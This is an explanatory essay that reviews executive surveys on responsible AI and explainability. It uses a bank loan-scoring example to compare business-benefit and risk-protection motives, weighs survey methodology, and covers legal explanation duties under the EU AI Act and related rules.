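# Why corporate managers value explainability and performance in machine learning: executive surveys and the business case for responsible AI

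## What explainability and responsible AI mean to a company, and who answers the surveys

Responsible AI is the set of policies, roles, tests and tools a company uses to keep its AI systems accurate, fair, secure, lawful and accountable. The term covers older statistical models as well as chatbots and AI agents. Consultancies and business schools now regularly survey executives about responsible AI. The reasons executives give for adopting it, called drivers, fall into four categories: business benefit, customer expectations, risk and regulation.

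Executives also say they want AI systems to be explainable, although few of them will ever examine a model. Why do companies invest in responsible AI, and what do these executives want from explainability?

### A bank that scores loan applications

Suppose a bank uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. A developer trains a model on past borrowers' income, debts, credit history and whether they repaid. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year scores 14%, so the bank refuses the loan.

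At least five people have an interest in that score and want to know different things about it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes what financial supervisors expect banks to know about their models, and includes most of the five in some form.

The developer wants to know which inputs move the scores across all applicants and whether the patterns will hold for next year's borrowers. The loan officer is handling one application, and its score may look odd. Under US supervisory guidance, staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs do not seem to make sense, so the officer needs enough information to object.

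The responsible executive, perhaps the chief risk officer, handles no files. International standards for the models that set a bank's capital make the board and senior management responsible for understanding the consequences and limits of the outputs. In practice, they need to know where the model is likely to fail, what a failure would cost and who has checked. Customers want to know why they were refused, what would change the decision and where to complain. The regulator wants evidence that the bank can account for its decisions, because unlawful discrimination or loans priced too low for their risk can go unnoticed when a model is opaque.

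Most existing rules, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, do not distinguish between these audiences. Most survey questions about "explainability" do not either.

### What counts as an explanation

Explainability is the degree to which a company can tell people, in terms they can use, why an AI system produced its output. Regulators word it differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote US agencies, which define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and the OECD, which asks that people affected by an outcome be able to understand it. A technical chart of input weights might satisfy the US definition but would be useless to an applicant who received a refusal letter.

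MIT Sloan's *What is artificial intelligence explainability?* describes explainability as a quality that lets users "understand and trust" how models operate. Understanding does not always bring trust, and a loan officer who understands a model may rightly trust it less. An executive who asks for explainability in this sense is asking for both reasons and confidence, and it is hard to tell from a survey answer which matters more.

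Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. These are interpretable models. A short decision tree is one: if the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, refuse; otherwise, if debts exceed 40% of income, refuse; otherwise, lend. The loan officer can follow the path with a finger. A scorecard, which awards points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up, is another. A generalised additive model is a more flexible relative of the scorecard:

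$$\text{score} = a + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_3(\text{credit history})$$

Each input has its own curve, the bank can plot every curve on a page, and the score is the sum. (Usage varies here too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for how a model works inside and "explainability" for why it gave an output; the US standards institute NIST has the two words nearly the other way round.)

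A deep neural network has nothing comparable to read. Its parameters, which number in the thousands or more, interact in non-linear ways, so nobody can trace the 14% back through them to a rule. The bank can still produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has given its output. Three methods are common.

- SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. It measures how much the prediction changes when each input becomes known, and averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive. If the average applicant scores 6%, the refused applicant's 14% might break down as 6, plus 5 points for high debts, plus 4 for a short credit history, minus 1 for a steady job.
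- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model then shows which inputs mattered most near this one applicant.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision: with an income of £45,000, the bank would have made the loan.

All three describe the model from the outside, so their explanations can be wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the known faults of these methods. Instability means that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.

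The breakdown of the 14% is a local explanation, because it accounts for one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, for example that debt moves scores more than income does across the bank's loan book. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while refused customers mostly need local ones. The executive's needs are harder to classify, because a global explanation such as a ranking of inputs doesn't show a chief risk officer how much money the bank could lose.

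Loan scoring is also easier to explain than the output of a large language model. A language model that drafts the refusal letters chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a different letter. Singapore's financial regulator, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, found a general lack of established methods for explaining what such systems produce. An executive who says in a 2026 survey that explainability matters could be thinking of either kind of system.

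### Two senses of performance

"Performance" is similarly ambiguous. Predictive performance is how often a model's outputs are right, or how close they come, on cases it has not seen. The developer measures it by holding back some past loans during training and checking whether, among borrowers given a default risk of around 10%, about one in ten defaulted. Business performance is the system's effect on revenue, cost, speed or quality once it is in use, such as smaller loan losses, quicker decisions or fewer staff hours per application.

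A machine learning model's financial benefit to a company depends on more than its accuracy. If loan officers override a model that predicts default better than its predecessor, the bank earns nothing from the improvement. A new model that is no more accurate than the old one may still save the bank a good deal of money by handling applications in seconds.

Business performance also looks different depending on where one measures it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's general survey of AI use (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80% of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37% attribute any of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of operating profit) to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Managers who put performance ahead of explainability might mean accuracy, time saved or profit, and which one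 they mean matters because the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain.

### Responsible AI inside the bank

For the loan model, responsible AI consists of fairly concrete tasks. A named person at the bank is responsible for the model. Before launch, a team sets an accuracy target and a failure threshold, and compares approval and error rates across demographic groups. After launch, the team monitors the model for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as borrowers and the economy change. The bank also secures applicants' data and gives refused customers a way to appeal.

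Published definitions of responsible AI mostly agree, but they differ on whether to include business aims. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines responsible AI as practices that keep systems safe, fair and beneficial and performing as intended. Consultancies add business aims to the definition. PwC (2025) includes alignment with business goals, and BCG (2022) and its partner *MIT Sloan Management Review* describe AI that serves individuals and society "while still achieving transformative business impact." When the definition already includes business impact, it is less informative that executives associate responsible AI with business benefit.

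The chief risk officer can come to rely on the loan model through model inspection or assurance. Model inspection means examining the model's inputs, its structure or its individual outputs. Assurance is evidence from testing, review and monitoring that lets someone rely on a system without examining it personally. PwC recommends the three lines of defence, an arrangement long familiar in banking. The first line builds and runs the model, the second reviews and governs it, and the third audits. The developer and the validators then inspect the model, and the chief risk officer reads their reports.

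All four drivers apply to the bank. Better-tested scores mean fewer bad loans (business benefit). Applicants expect fair treatment and a reason for a refusal (customer expectations). A biased or broken model can lose the bank money and damage its reputation (risk), and supervisors can penalise the bank for it (regulation). Discovering that the model turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood would involve all four drivers. When a questionnaire lists them as separate options, business benefit tends to rank near the top, but the ranking depends partly on how the sponsor defined the options.

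### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

Most of the evidence on executives' motives comes from firms that sell advice on responsible AI, including BCG, McKinsey, PwC, EY and Deloitte. IBM, which also surveys executives, sells AI software as well as advice.

BCG ran its responsible AI surveys with *MIT Sloan Management Review* and followed the 2022 round with one on AI tools bought from outside suppliers (BCG, 2023). BCG's current executive survey, AI Radar, covers AI investment generally. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) describes who took part in it. EY (2025) surveys top executives about responsible AI, while Deloitte's *State of AI* (2026) covers corporate AI more broadly. By contrast, NC State's *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* (2026) is a university survey, run with the accountants' body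 AICPA–CIMA.

| Survey | Who answered | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| BCG with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2022 | 1,093 executives, 96 countries | Over $100 million revenue |
| BCG with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2023 | 1,240 respondents, 87 countries | At least $100 million |
| EY, summer 2025 | 975 C-suite leaders, 21 countries | Over $1 billion |
| PwC, September–October 2025 | 310 US leaders, director level or above | A range of sizes |
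| NC State, fall 2025 | 1,735 executives, eight regions | Not restricted to one size band |
| BCG's AI Radar, via World Economic Forum, 2026 | 640 CEOs and 2,360 other leaders | Mostly $500 million or more |
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey), May–June 2026 | 1,719 participants at all levels | Both sides of $1 billion |

In the bank example, the survey respondent is usually the responsible executive, seldom a loan officer and never a customer. Large companies dominate several of the samples. EY's respondents all had some responsibility for AI, but most had little technical knowledge of it. When EY asked them to pick the right controls for five AI risks, on average 12% of all respondents and 11% of chief risk officers answered correctly.

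The wording of the questions needs as much attention as the sample. PwC asked leaders what they thought were the biggest benefits organisations "can gain" from responsible AI, so their answers describe what they think is possible for companies in general. A bank's chief risk officer could tick "improved return on AI investment" without having seen any such return at the bank, and even if the bank set up its responsible AI programme for other reasons.

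### The McKinsey maturity score

McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Survey, conducted with Stanford's AI Index, comes up most often in this field. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports responses from about 500 organisations, collected between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were directly responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions, or had expertise in these areas. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, also from McKinsey, covers the earlier round, which drew more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, from legal, data, engineering, risk and finance roles among others. Stanford HAI notes that the survey includes no responses from China. It also labels the two rounds 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey labels them 2025 and 2026, so readers may mistake the same pair of results for two different pairs.

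McKinsey converts the answers into a maturity score from 0 to 4, which measures how fully a company has put responsible AI practices in place. At level 1 a company has developed basic practices, and at level 2 it is working them into the organisation. At level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 a comprehensive programme is fully running. A bank at level 2 might have a written rule that every model needs independent validation, but a mortgage department that doesn't follow it yet.

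The average rose from 2.0 in the earlier round to 2.3 in the later one, so the typical company is still some way from having everything in place. Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or controls on AI agents, the systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. McKinsey reports an average of 2.6 for companies that have given clear responsibility to a dedicated governance role or to internal audit and ethics teams, compared with 1.8 for companies where nobody is clearly accountable.

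The rise is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable. McKinsey scored four dimensions in the earlier round and five in the later one, after adding agent controls. Agent controls were one of the weaker areas, so including them probably lowered the average. The samples also differ in size, and McKinsey does not report surveying the same companies in both rounds. The regional figures for the earlier round are hard to reconcile too, since McKinsey gives the United States a score of 2.4 while Stanford HAI gives North America as a whole 2.1.

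The score also relies on companies' own reports, which can be too favourable. In a separate survey by BCG GAMMA, BCG's data science unit, 55% of respondents overestimated the maturity of their responsible AI programmes, according to a BCG release that BizTechReports carried.

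## The view that responsible AI is good business

The consultancies explain the high rank of business benefit by saying that responsible AI is profitable. In their account, testing and monitoring a bank's loan model helps it earn money, because people use a system only if they trust it.

### How trust could turn into profit

The business case for responsible AI begins with adoption. *The AI ethics trust engine*, an IBM Institute for Business Value report on a survey of 915 executives, states that "AI that is not trusted does not get used". A bank has this problem if its loan officers keep overriding a good model. In the survey, 56% of organisations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as a key barrier to adopting AI. IBM merged the four concerns into one figure, so the figure does not show how many respondents had explainability in mind.

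Responsible AI may also speed up development. In the PwC article *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025) argue that a company that sorts its AI projects by risk can approve the low-risk ones quickly and keep the slow checks for the high-risk ones. They describe a financial services company whose developers had to satisfy two sets of rules, one for products in general and one for AI. Work went faster once the company merged the two and gave developers templates. This example supports well-organised governance, but it also suggests that the separate AI rules had been slowing the company down.

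When BCG (2021) announced its first survey of responsible AI programmes, Sylvain Duranton, who led its data science unit, said the smartest organisations were "moving beyond risk" to brand differentiation, easier recruiting and retention, and a culture of responsible innovation. The reasoning is that customers stay with a company they consider careful, and that skilled technical staff prefer to work for one. The IBM Institute for Business Value also sorted companies into four groups by their reasons for investing in AI ethics, and the largest group was mainly interested in standing out in the market. There is less evidence on recruitment, which neither PwC nor McKinsey listed as an answer option in its latest question about benefits.

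The last argument is that responsible AI improves the product. A team that checks a loan model for unfair refusals will probably find ordinary errors too, and can fix them before customers notice. *Responsible AI Management*, a 2023 Ohio State University survey by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, found that companies may gain most in product quality. Respondents said responsible AI helped with product innovation and meeting customer expectations, as well as preventing harm. They saw less value in it as a way to live up to corporate values. All reported at least some value, and almost 40% reported "a lot" or "a great deal".

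But those respondents were an unusual group. Hirsch and colleagues obtained 75 usable responses, although their main mailing list had 35,000 recipients, and they accepted only people who felt able to put a value on their company's programme. They warn that the results may therefore be too optimistic. Cisco, the network equipment maker, funded the work. A much larger survey, described by Mills, Singer and colleagues in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, also found that companies reported benefits. Half of those with mature programmes credited them with better products, against 19% of the rest.

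In one IBM case study of such product work, a global financial services firm reviewed the credit-scoring algorithm behind its loan pricing. The team checked whether each of the model's 165 inputs had a plausible causal link to a borrower's ability to repay, and removed three that did not. IBM presents the case as part of the business argument for AI ethics. The executive in charge, however, justified the spending by the reputational risk it avoided, so a survey respondent at the firm could reasonably choose either reason.

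### Asking for one main reason

BCG made its survey respondents choose, and Mills, Duranton and colleagues published the results in March 2021 in *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* The results are best read as history, because ChatGPT did not exist yet and the European Commission had not proposed the AI Act. Most respondents were presumably thinking of predictive models like the loan scorer, and few faced a law written specifically for AI.

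The survey covered 1,034 large organisations in six regions and nine industries, including the public sector. Each organisation had to be using AI already and have at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. Respondents had to be managers or above who worked directly on developing, using or managing an AI system. Mills and colleagues call them senior executives, but middle managers could also have qualified.

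Each respondent gave one primary reason for pursuing responsible AI. The table shows the answers for the whole sample and for the companies BCG rated most and least advanced.

| Primary reason | All | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business benefits | 42% | 45% | 36% |
| Customer expectations | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Risk mitigation | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Regulatory compliance | 14% | 16% | 11% |
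| Social responsibility | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Total | 98% | 99% | 89% |

Business benefits were clearly the most common answer, while risk mitigation and regulatory compliance together reached only 30%. The category was broad, since BCG's examples ranged from higher sales to recruitment and company culture, but the lead is large enough to take seriously. As one might expect, BCG reports that public-sector bodies were less focused on business benefits than carmakers and industrial goods companies were.

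The comparison between leading and lagging companies is much weaker evidence. Mills and colleagues conclude that as programmes mature, companies become more interested in business benefits and less in risk. But only about 145 companies were lagging and 217 leading. Even with random sampling, the nine-point gap in the share citing business benefits would have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The lagging companies' answers also add up to only 89%, and BCG does not explain the missing 11 points. If those respondents gave no usable reason and are excluded, the lagging figure for business benefits rises from 36% to 40%, which closes about half the gap.

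Leading companies also cite regulatory compliance more often, which fits poorly with the idea that mature companies leave protective motives behind. Compliance and risk mitigation together account for 28% of leading companies and 30% of lagging ones. Even if the gap in business benefits is real, it would not show whether the business motive or the mature programme came first. A company with a finished programme has had time to notice benefits, and its responsible AI team to learn which justification gets a budget approved.

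The same survey found that 55% of organisations overrated their own responsible AI programmes. Respondents first placed their organisation on a simple scale: 35% said they had fully implemented responsible AI, 52% had partially implemented it, 11% had only defined principles and 2% had made no progress. They then answered 21 detailed questions on seven areas, including fairness, privacy, explainability and human authority over AI systems. BCG used cluster analysis, which groups similar sets of answers, to sort the organisations into four stages: lagging (14%), developing (34%), advanced (31%) and leading (21%). Of those claiming full implementation, 54% were less advanced than they had said. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that 26% of companies said they had deployed AI at scale, but only 12% also had a fully implemented responsible AI programme.

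BCG's check relied on the same person's answers to more specific questions, so nobody outside the company verified them. The result also suits BCG, which sells help with such programmes. Still, people who misjudge how much of a programme exists will probably misjudge what it achieves too. Their answers about motives may be more reliable, since a manager can know why the company started a programme even if they are wrong about its current state.

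### Asking what companies could gain

In autumn 2025, PwC asked 310 US business leaders about the benefits of responsible AI and let them choose as many as they liked. Of these, 58% chose return on investment and efficiency, 55% customer experience and innovation, and 51% cybersecurity and data protection. PwC concludes that value creation is the primary benefit and that regulatory, security and compliance benefits come "only third on the list".

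PwC's wording becomes stronger from the questionnaire to the headline. The question asked which benefits organisations "can gain". In the discussion of the results, 58% of respondents "say that Responsible AI initiatives improve" returns. The summary at the top says responsible AI is "boosting ROI", and a quotation further down describes organisations as "realizing measurable returns". In *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025), a PwC interview, the firm's US AI assurance leader, Jennifer Kosar, reports that 58% said responsible AI "can enhance ROI", which matches the question. She also says executives "are already seeing business results", which answers to this question could not establish.

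Most companies may not have measured such returns. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues report that in PwC's 2024 survey, the top reason executives gave for forgoing responsible AI measures was that they could not quantify the effects. PwC's own estimate that responsible AI can raise a company's value by up to 4% comes from a simulation of hypothetical companies. The 58% figure is still of some use, because a chief risk officer who believes that better testing can raise the return on a loan model may well fund the testing, whether or not anyone has measured the return.

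### Asking what policies have done

The McKinsey data in the AI Index 2026 are based more directly on experience, because respondents could select several effects that responsible AI policies had had in their own organisations. Stanford HAI compares the 2024 and 2025 survey rounds and interprets the results as a growing positive effect.

Some of that growth occurred because the share of organisations without any responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, and an organisation without policies cannot report effects from them. The last two columns of the table exclude those organisations, on the assumption that they selected no other answer.

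| Reported effect | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | With policies, 2024 | With policies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better business operations | 32% | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| More customer trust | 26% | 30% | 34% | 34% |
| More user adoption | not asked | 29% | not asked | 33% |
| Better business outcomes, such as revenue | 21% | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| Fewer AI incidents | 17% | 25% | 22% | 28% |
| Stronger brand reputation | 23% | 23% | 30% | 26% |
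| No significant effect | 18% | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| Faster time to market | 14% | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| Slower time to market | 12% | 16% | 16% | 18% |

Among organisations that had policies, the shares reporting better operations and more customer trust did not grow, though results for business outcomes and incidents improved somewhat. Companies that adopted their first policy in 2025 may have had too little time to see results, which would lower the later figures.

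McKinsey concludes more boldly that companies increasingly see AI trust as a business enabler and less as a compliance exercise. One of its two reasons is that respondents reported improvements more often than negative outcomes. However, the survey listed seven favourable effects and only one unfavourable one, slower time to market. A bank that had spent heavily on validation and abandoned a profitable model as a result could not have reported either cost. Respondents could report both a favourable and an unfavourable effect only for speed, where 19% reported faster time to market and 16% slower. In a sample of about 500, that three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

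McKinsey's other reason is that some regulatory frameworks have lost influence. The share of organisations saying that GDPR, the EU's data protection law, influenced their responsible AI decisions did fall from 65% to 60%. But in the same data, the EU AI Act's influence rose slightly, and the share of organisations reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%. That looks more like a change in which rules matter than a retreat from compliance.

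### Why the rankings do not line up

Suppose a regulator criticises a bank's loan model, and the chief risk officer responds by setting up a responsible AI programme. The programme catches data errors, and loan applications then move faster. The officer would truthfully answer "regulatory compliance" if a survey asked for the primary reason for the programme. The officer might choose "return on investment" if asked what organisations can gain, and "better operations" if asked what the policies have done. The same programme would then support three different rankings of what matters to companies, depending on the question.

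Survey results also depend on how many answers respondents can choose and how the survey divides them up. PwC spread protection over at least three options: cybersecurity and data protection, reduced compliance or regulatory risk, and protected brand and reputation. Suppose ten executives answer such a question, and six tick return on investment, five cybersecurity, four compliance and four brand protection. Return on investment comes first, but the thirteen ticks for protection could include at least one from every executive. PwC also split commercial gains into several options, so the division may not favour either side overall, but cybersecurity's third place is weak evidence of how many leaders value protection.

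BCG's survey let each executive name only one reason, while PwC's let them tick several. PwC's percentages do not show which reason executives who ticked both return and protection would have chosen if limited to one. The 42% in BCG's survey and the 58% in PwC's therefore do not show that the business motive grew between 2021 and 2025. The samples also differ, since BCG surveyed large organisations around the world and PwC surveyed US companies of various sizes.

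In an IBM Institute for Business Value survey, 61% of respondents said investing in AI ethics had increased trust in their organisations, while only 30% in the McKinsey data reported increased customer trust. IBM's answer option could include trust among employees and partners, which may account for much of the difference.

Across the surveys, a substantial share of managers connect responsible AI with commercial gain, however the question is asked. In the one survey that made managers choose a single reason for it, more chose business benefits than risk and regulation combined, and the fewest chose social responsibility. The surveys don't establish how far business benefits still lead today, or whether managers who expect a gain would pay for responsible AI without a regulator or a scandal to prompt them.

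### The business case as a way to win budgets

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners, and more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. If executives were as convinced of the returns as the surveys suggest, one would expect them to fund responsible AI more generously. IBM's report tells companies they don't have to choose between business goals and ethical values, but 62% of its respondents reported regular tension between the two.

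The review also suggests that some of the survey answers come from practitioners, who told researchers that stressing long-term financial value was one of their main strategies for persuading leaders to invest. An executive who later selects "business benefits" may be repeating the argument that practitioners used to get funding. The argument can be sincere and correct, but several of the studies warn that companies that rely on it too heavily end up with a branding exercise. Deng and colleagues distinguish this general promise of profit from specific customer demand, which practitioners found more immediately persuasive.

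For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies about what had led their employers to prioritize responsible AI. All of them mentioned fear of bad press, while the prospect of good press seemed to matter little, with the notable exception of a public ethics award. This is a problem for the claim about brand, since it suggests that companies care more about avoiding damage than about earning a reputation for responsibility. Ten of the 16 said responsible AI came second to the product's usefulness and to financial success, and one doubted that any company would care much "until it starts hurting their wallets".

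The interviews partly support the business case. Many participants said their companies used responsible AI to set themselves apart from competitors, particularly after large technology firms had visibly cut their responsible AI teams. One explained that it was easier to compete with richer companies on responsibility than on generative AI. There were only sixteen participants, most of them engineers or scientists and many recruited through personal networks, so the interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. However, participants described particular decisions, which tick-box surveys do not capture.

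A company profits from standing out as responsible only if buyers can see the difference. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, says they currently cannot. Two banks might publish the same fair-lending principles, though only one tests its loan model properly. Applicants and investors cannot reliably tell them apart, so the careful bank bears the cost of testing but cannot charge more for its loans. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues made a similar point about companies competing to look responsible, saying that a company doesn't have to do much because nobody agrees on how much is enough.

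This objection applies mainly to gains that depend on outsiders, such as brand and customer loyalty. The careful bank can still benefit internally if its loan officers use the scores and its developers catch errors early, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* accepts survey evidence that responsible AI can speed up adoption. The McKinsey data fit this division between internal and external gains fairly well. In both rounds, companies reported better operations more often than any other effect, while the share reporting a stronger brand stayed at 23% even as many more companies adopted policies.

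## The view that responsible AI is protection against losses and legal trouble

A second explanation of managers' motives is that companies practise responsible AI mainly to avoid losses and legal trouble. When a model fails, the company loses money and someone has to answer for it. If a bank's model refuses loans to women more often than to men with the same finances, for example, people will soon know who approved it. The gains from responsible AI are harder to trace. Loan officers who trust a well-tested model may process applications a little faster, but the bank cannot tell how much of the year's profit came from the testing.

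The main reason executives gave PwC for forgoing responsible AI measures was that they could not quantify the effects. A legal duty also avoids this problem. A chief risk officer who needs money to meet a legal requirement doesn't have to quantify the effects, because the bank cannot lawfully lend without meeting it.

In BCG's 2021 survey, only 30% of respondents gave risk or compliance as their main reason for pursuing responsible AI, which seems to count against this view. The figure may be low because few AI laws existed then, and because people rarely describe obeying the law as their reason for doing something.

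Stanford HAI reports that 41% of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most companies with under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Large companies have more regulators to satisfy, but they also have more money and more AI, so these figures do not settle whether companies fund responsible AI to protect themselves against losses and legal trouble.

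### Nearly every company, or one in twelve

In EY's 2025 survey of 975 top executives, reported in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 99% said AI-related risks had cost their company money, and 64% put the losses above $1 million. EY "conservatively" estimates the average loss at $4.4 million per affected company, or $4.3 billion across the sample.

EY probably calculated the average from loss bands, since it also compares companies that lost more than $10 million with those that lost $1 million or less. Such an average depends on the amount the analyst assigns to each band, especially the open-ended top one. The period the losses cover is also uncertain, because Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes the British losses as those of the past year, but EY's UK announcement gives no period.

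EY counts losses broadly. The most common sources of harm were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Among the 100 British respondents, EY also lists poor training data and high energy use. EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?* adds money spent on pilots that never scale. By that standard, almost any large company that has experimented with AI will have lost something, so it is unsurprising that only 1% had not.

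The 57% for non-compliance looks odd given that respondents reported legal problems and reputational damage less often, according to Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025). Most of the EU AI Act did not yet apply when EY ran the survey in the summer of 2025, so some respondents may have been counting the cost of preparing for new rules, or of breaking older ones such as data protection law. Problems with explainability were also among the less common sources of harm, although EY expects them to grow.

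McKinsey's AI trust survey produced a far lower figure, with 8% of organisations reporting an AI incident in both the 2024 and 2025 rounds. According to Stanford HAI, the survey used the OECD's definition of an incident as an event where an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

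The two definitions overlap only in part, as some possible events at the bank show.

| Event at the bank | A loss in EY's sense? | An incident in the OECD's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| It abandons a $2 million pilot that never worked | Yes | No |
| It finds data errors before launch and pays to rebuild the model | Yes | No |
| The model unlawfully refuses applicants from one ethnic group, and nobody notices | Not yet | Yes |
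| A chatbot reveals customers' data, and the bank compensates them | Yes | Yes |

The third event would be missing from both surveys, because executives can only report what they know about. Companies that monitor their models well may therefore report more incidents than careless ones. The samples also differ, because EY surveyed only large companies, while McKinsey's respondents came from companies of many sizes.

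AI failures may still be growing, even though the share of organisations in McKinsey's survey that had AI incidents held steady at 8%. The AI Incident Database, a public register of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Among the surveyed organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, but that rise is very uncertain because 8% of about 500 organisations is only about 40.

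EY's strongest evidence that safeguards prevent losses is that companies with losses over $10 million had an average of 4.5 of the ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies with losses of $1 million or less. Companies with defined responsible AI principles had also experienced 30% fewer of the risks. Better controls may well have prevented some losses, but companies with more AI systems have more that can go wrong, and EY does not report adjusting for company size or AI use.

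### When a safeguard pays for itself

A company that sees responsible AI as protection can decide what to buy in roughly the way it decides on a sprinkler system. A safeguard is worth its cost on average if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where *p* is the yearly chance of a loss, *r* is the share of the loss that the safeguard prevents, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is what the safeguard costs each year.

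Suppose the bank is considering independent validation of all its models at $400,000 a year. It assumes that validation would prevent a quarter of losses (*r* = 0.25) and uses EY's average of $4.4 million for *L*. For *p*, it could take either the 8% of organisations with incidents or the 99% with losses, treating each as a yearly chance:

$$0.08 \times 0.25 \times \$4.4\text{ million} = \$88{,}000$$

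$$0.99 \times 0.25 \times \$4.4\text{ million} = \$1{,}089{,}000$$

Validation costs more than four times what it saves under the first figure, but saves nearly three times what it costs under the second. The ratio of savings to cost is about twelve times higher with the second figure, although the bank and its models are the same. Someone selling validation services would therefore have an incentive to quote the 99% figure.

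In practice, *r* and *L* would change with the definition too. An incident that breaches people's rights may cost far more than an abandoned pilot. For the two calculations to give the same answer, the average incident would have to cost about $54 million. Validation is also much better at catching a discriminatory model than at preventing the failure of a pilot that nobody wanted.

The bank would do better to estimate each kind of loss separately and add up the results. The numbers below are invented, except for the $30 million maximum fine. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a company with a turnover of $1 billion could be fined up to that amount, 3% of its turnover, for breaking them.

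| Kind of loss | *p* | *r* | *L* | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful discrimination | 0.02 | 0.50 | $30 million | $300,000 |
| Errors in the data | 0.50 | 0.40 | $0.5 million | $100,000 |
| Failed pilots | 0.60 | 0.05 | $3 million | $90,000 |
| Total | | | | $490,000 |

Validation now saves the bank more than it costs, and most of the saving comes from the event the bank expects once in fifty years. The financial case for protection depends heavily on rare, expensive failures like this one, and neither survey measures how often they happen or what they cost. A bank may also reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a loss that could threaten its licence, for the same reason people insure their houses.

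### What the law requires a lender to explain

When a law requires a safeguard, the company has to pay for it even if it costs more than it saves. Two kinds of legal duty affect explainability. A duty to explain decisions requires a bank, for example, to tell a rejected applicant why it refused the loan. A duty to document systems requires the bank to record how it built, tested and monitors the model, mostly for validators and regulators. A bank can meet one duty and fail the other, since it might write a 300-page validation report and still send useless refusal letters, or send clear letters without having tested its model properly.

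| Rule | Explaining a decision | Documenting a system | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Technical documentation, logs, risk management | Documentation duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027; start of the right to explanation unclear |
| GDPR | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Records and impact assessments | In force since 2018 |
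| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific main reasons for a refusal | Records of applications, but no general duty to document the model | In force |
| US bank guidance on model risk | None | Development, validation and known limits | Supervisory guidance, not a statute |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results and main criteria, as far as technically feasible | Risk management and records of safety measures | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

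The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a week before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

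Some lenders will have even longer, because the provider of a system already in lawful use when the duties start does not have to meet them until it significantly changes the design. A bank that launches its loan model in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could avoid the new documentation duties for years.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the lender has to provide this explanation, while the system's developer has to supply instructions containing the information the lender needs.

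It is unclear whether this right already applies. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only three sections of the Act. Article 86 is not in any of them, so on a literal reading the right began on 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system and the developer's duty to supply instructions. An applicant refused a loan today could claim the right, but the bank could reply that the law does not yet classify its model as high-risk.

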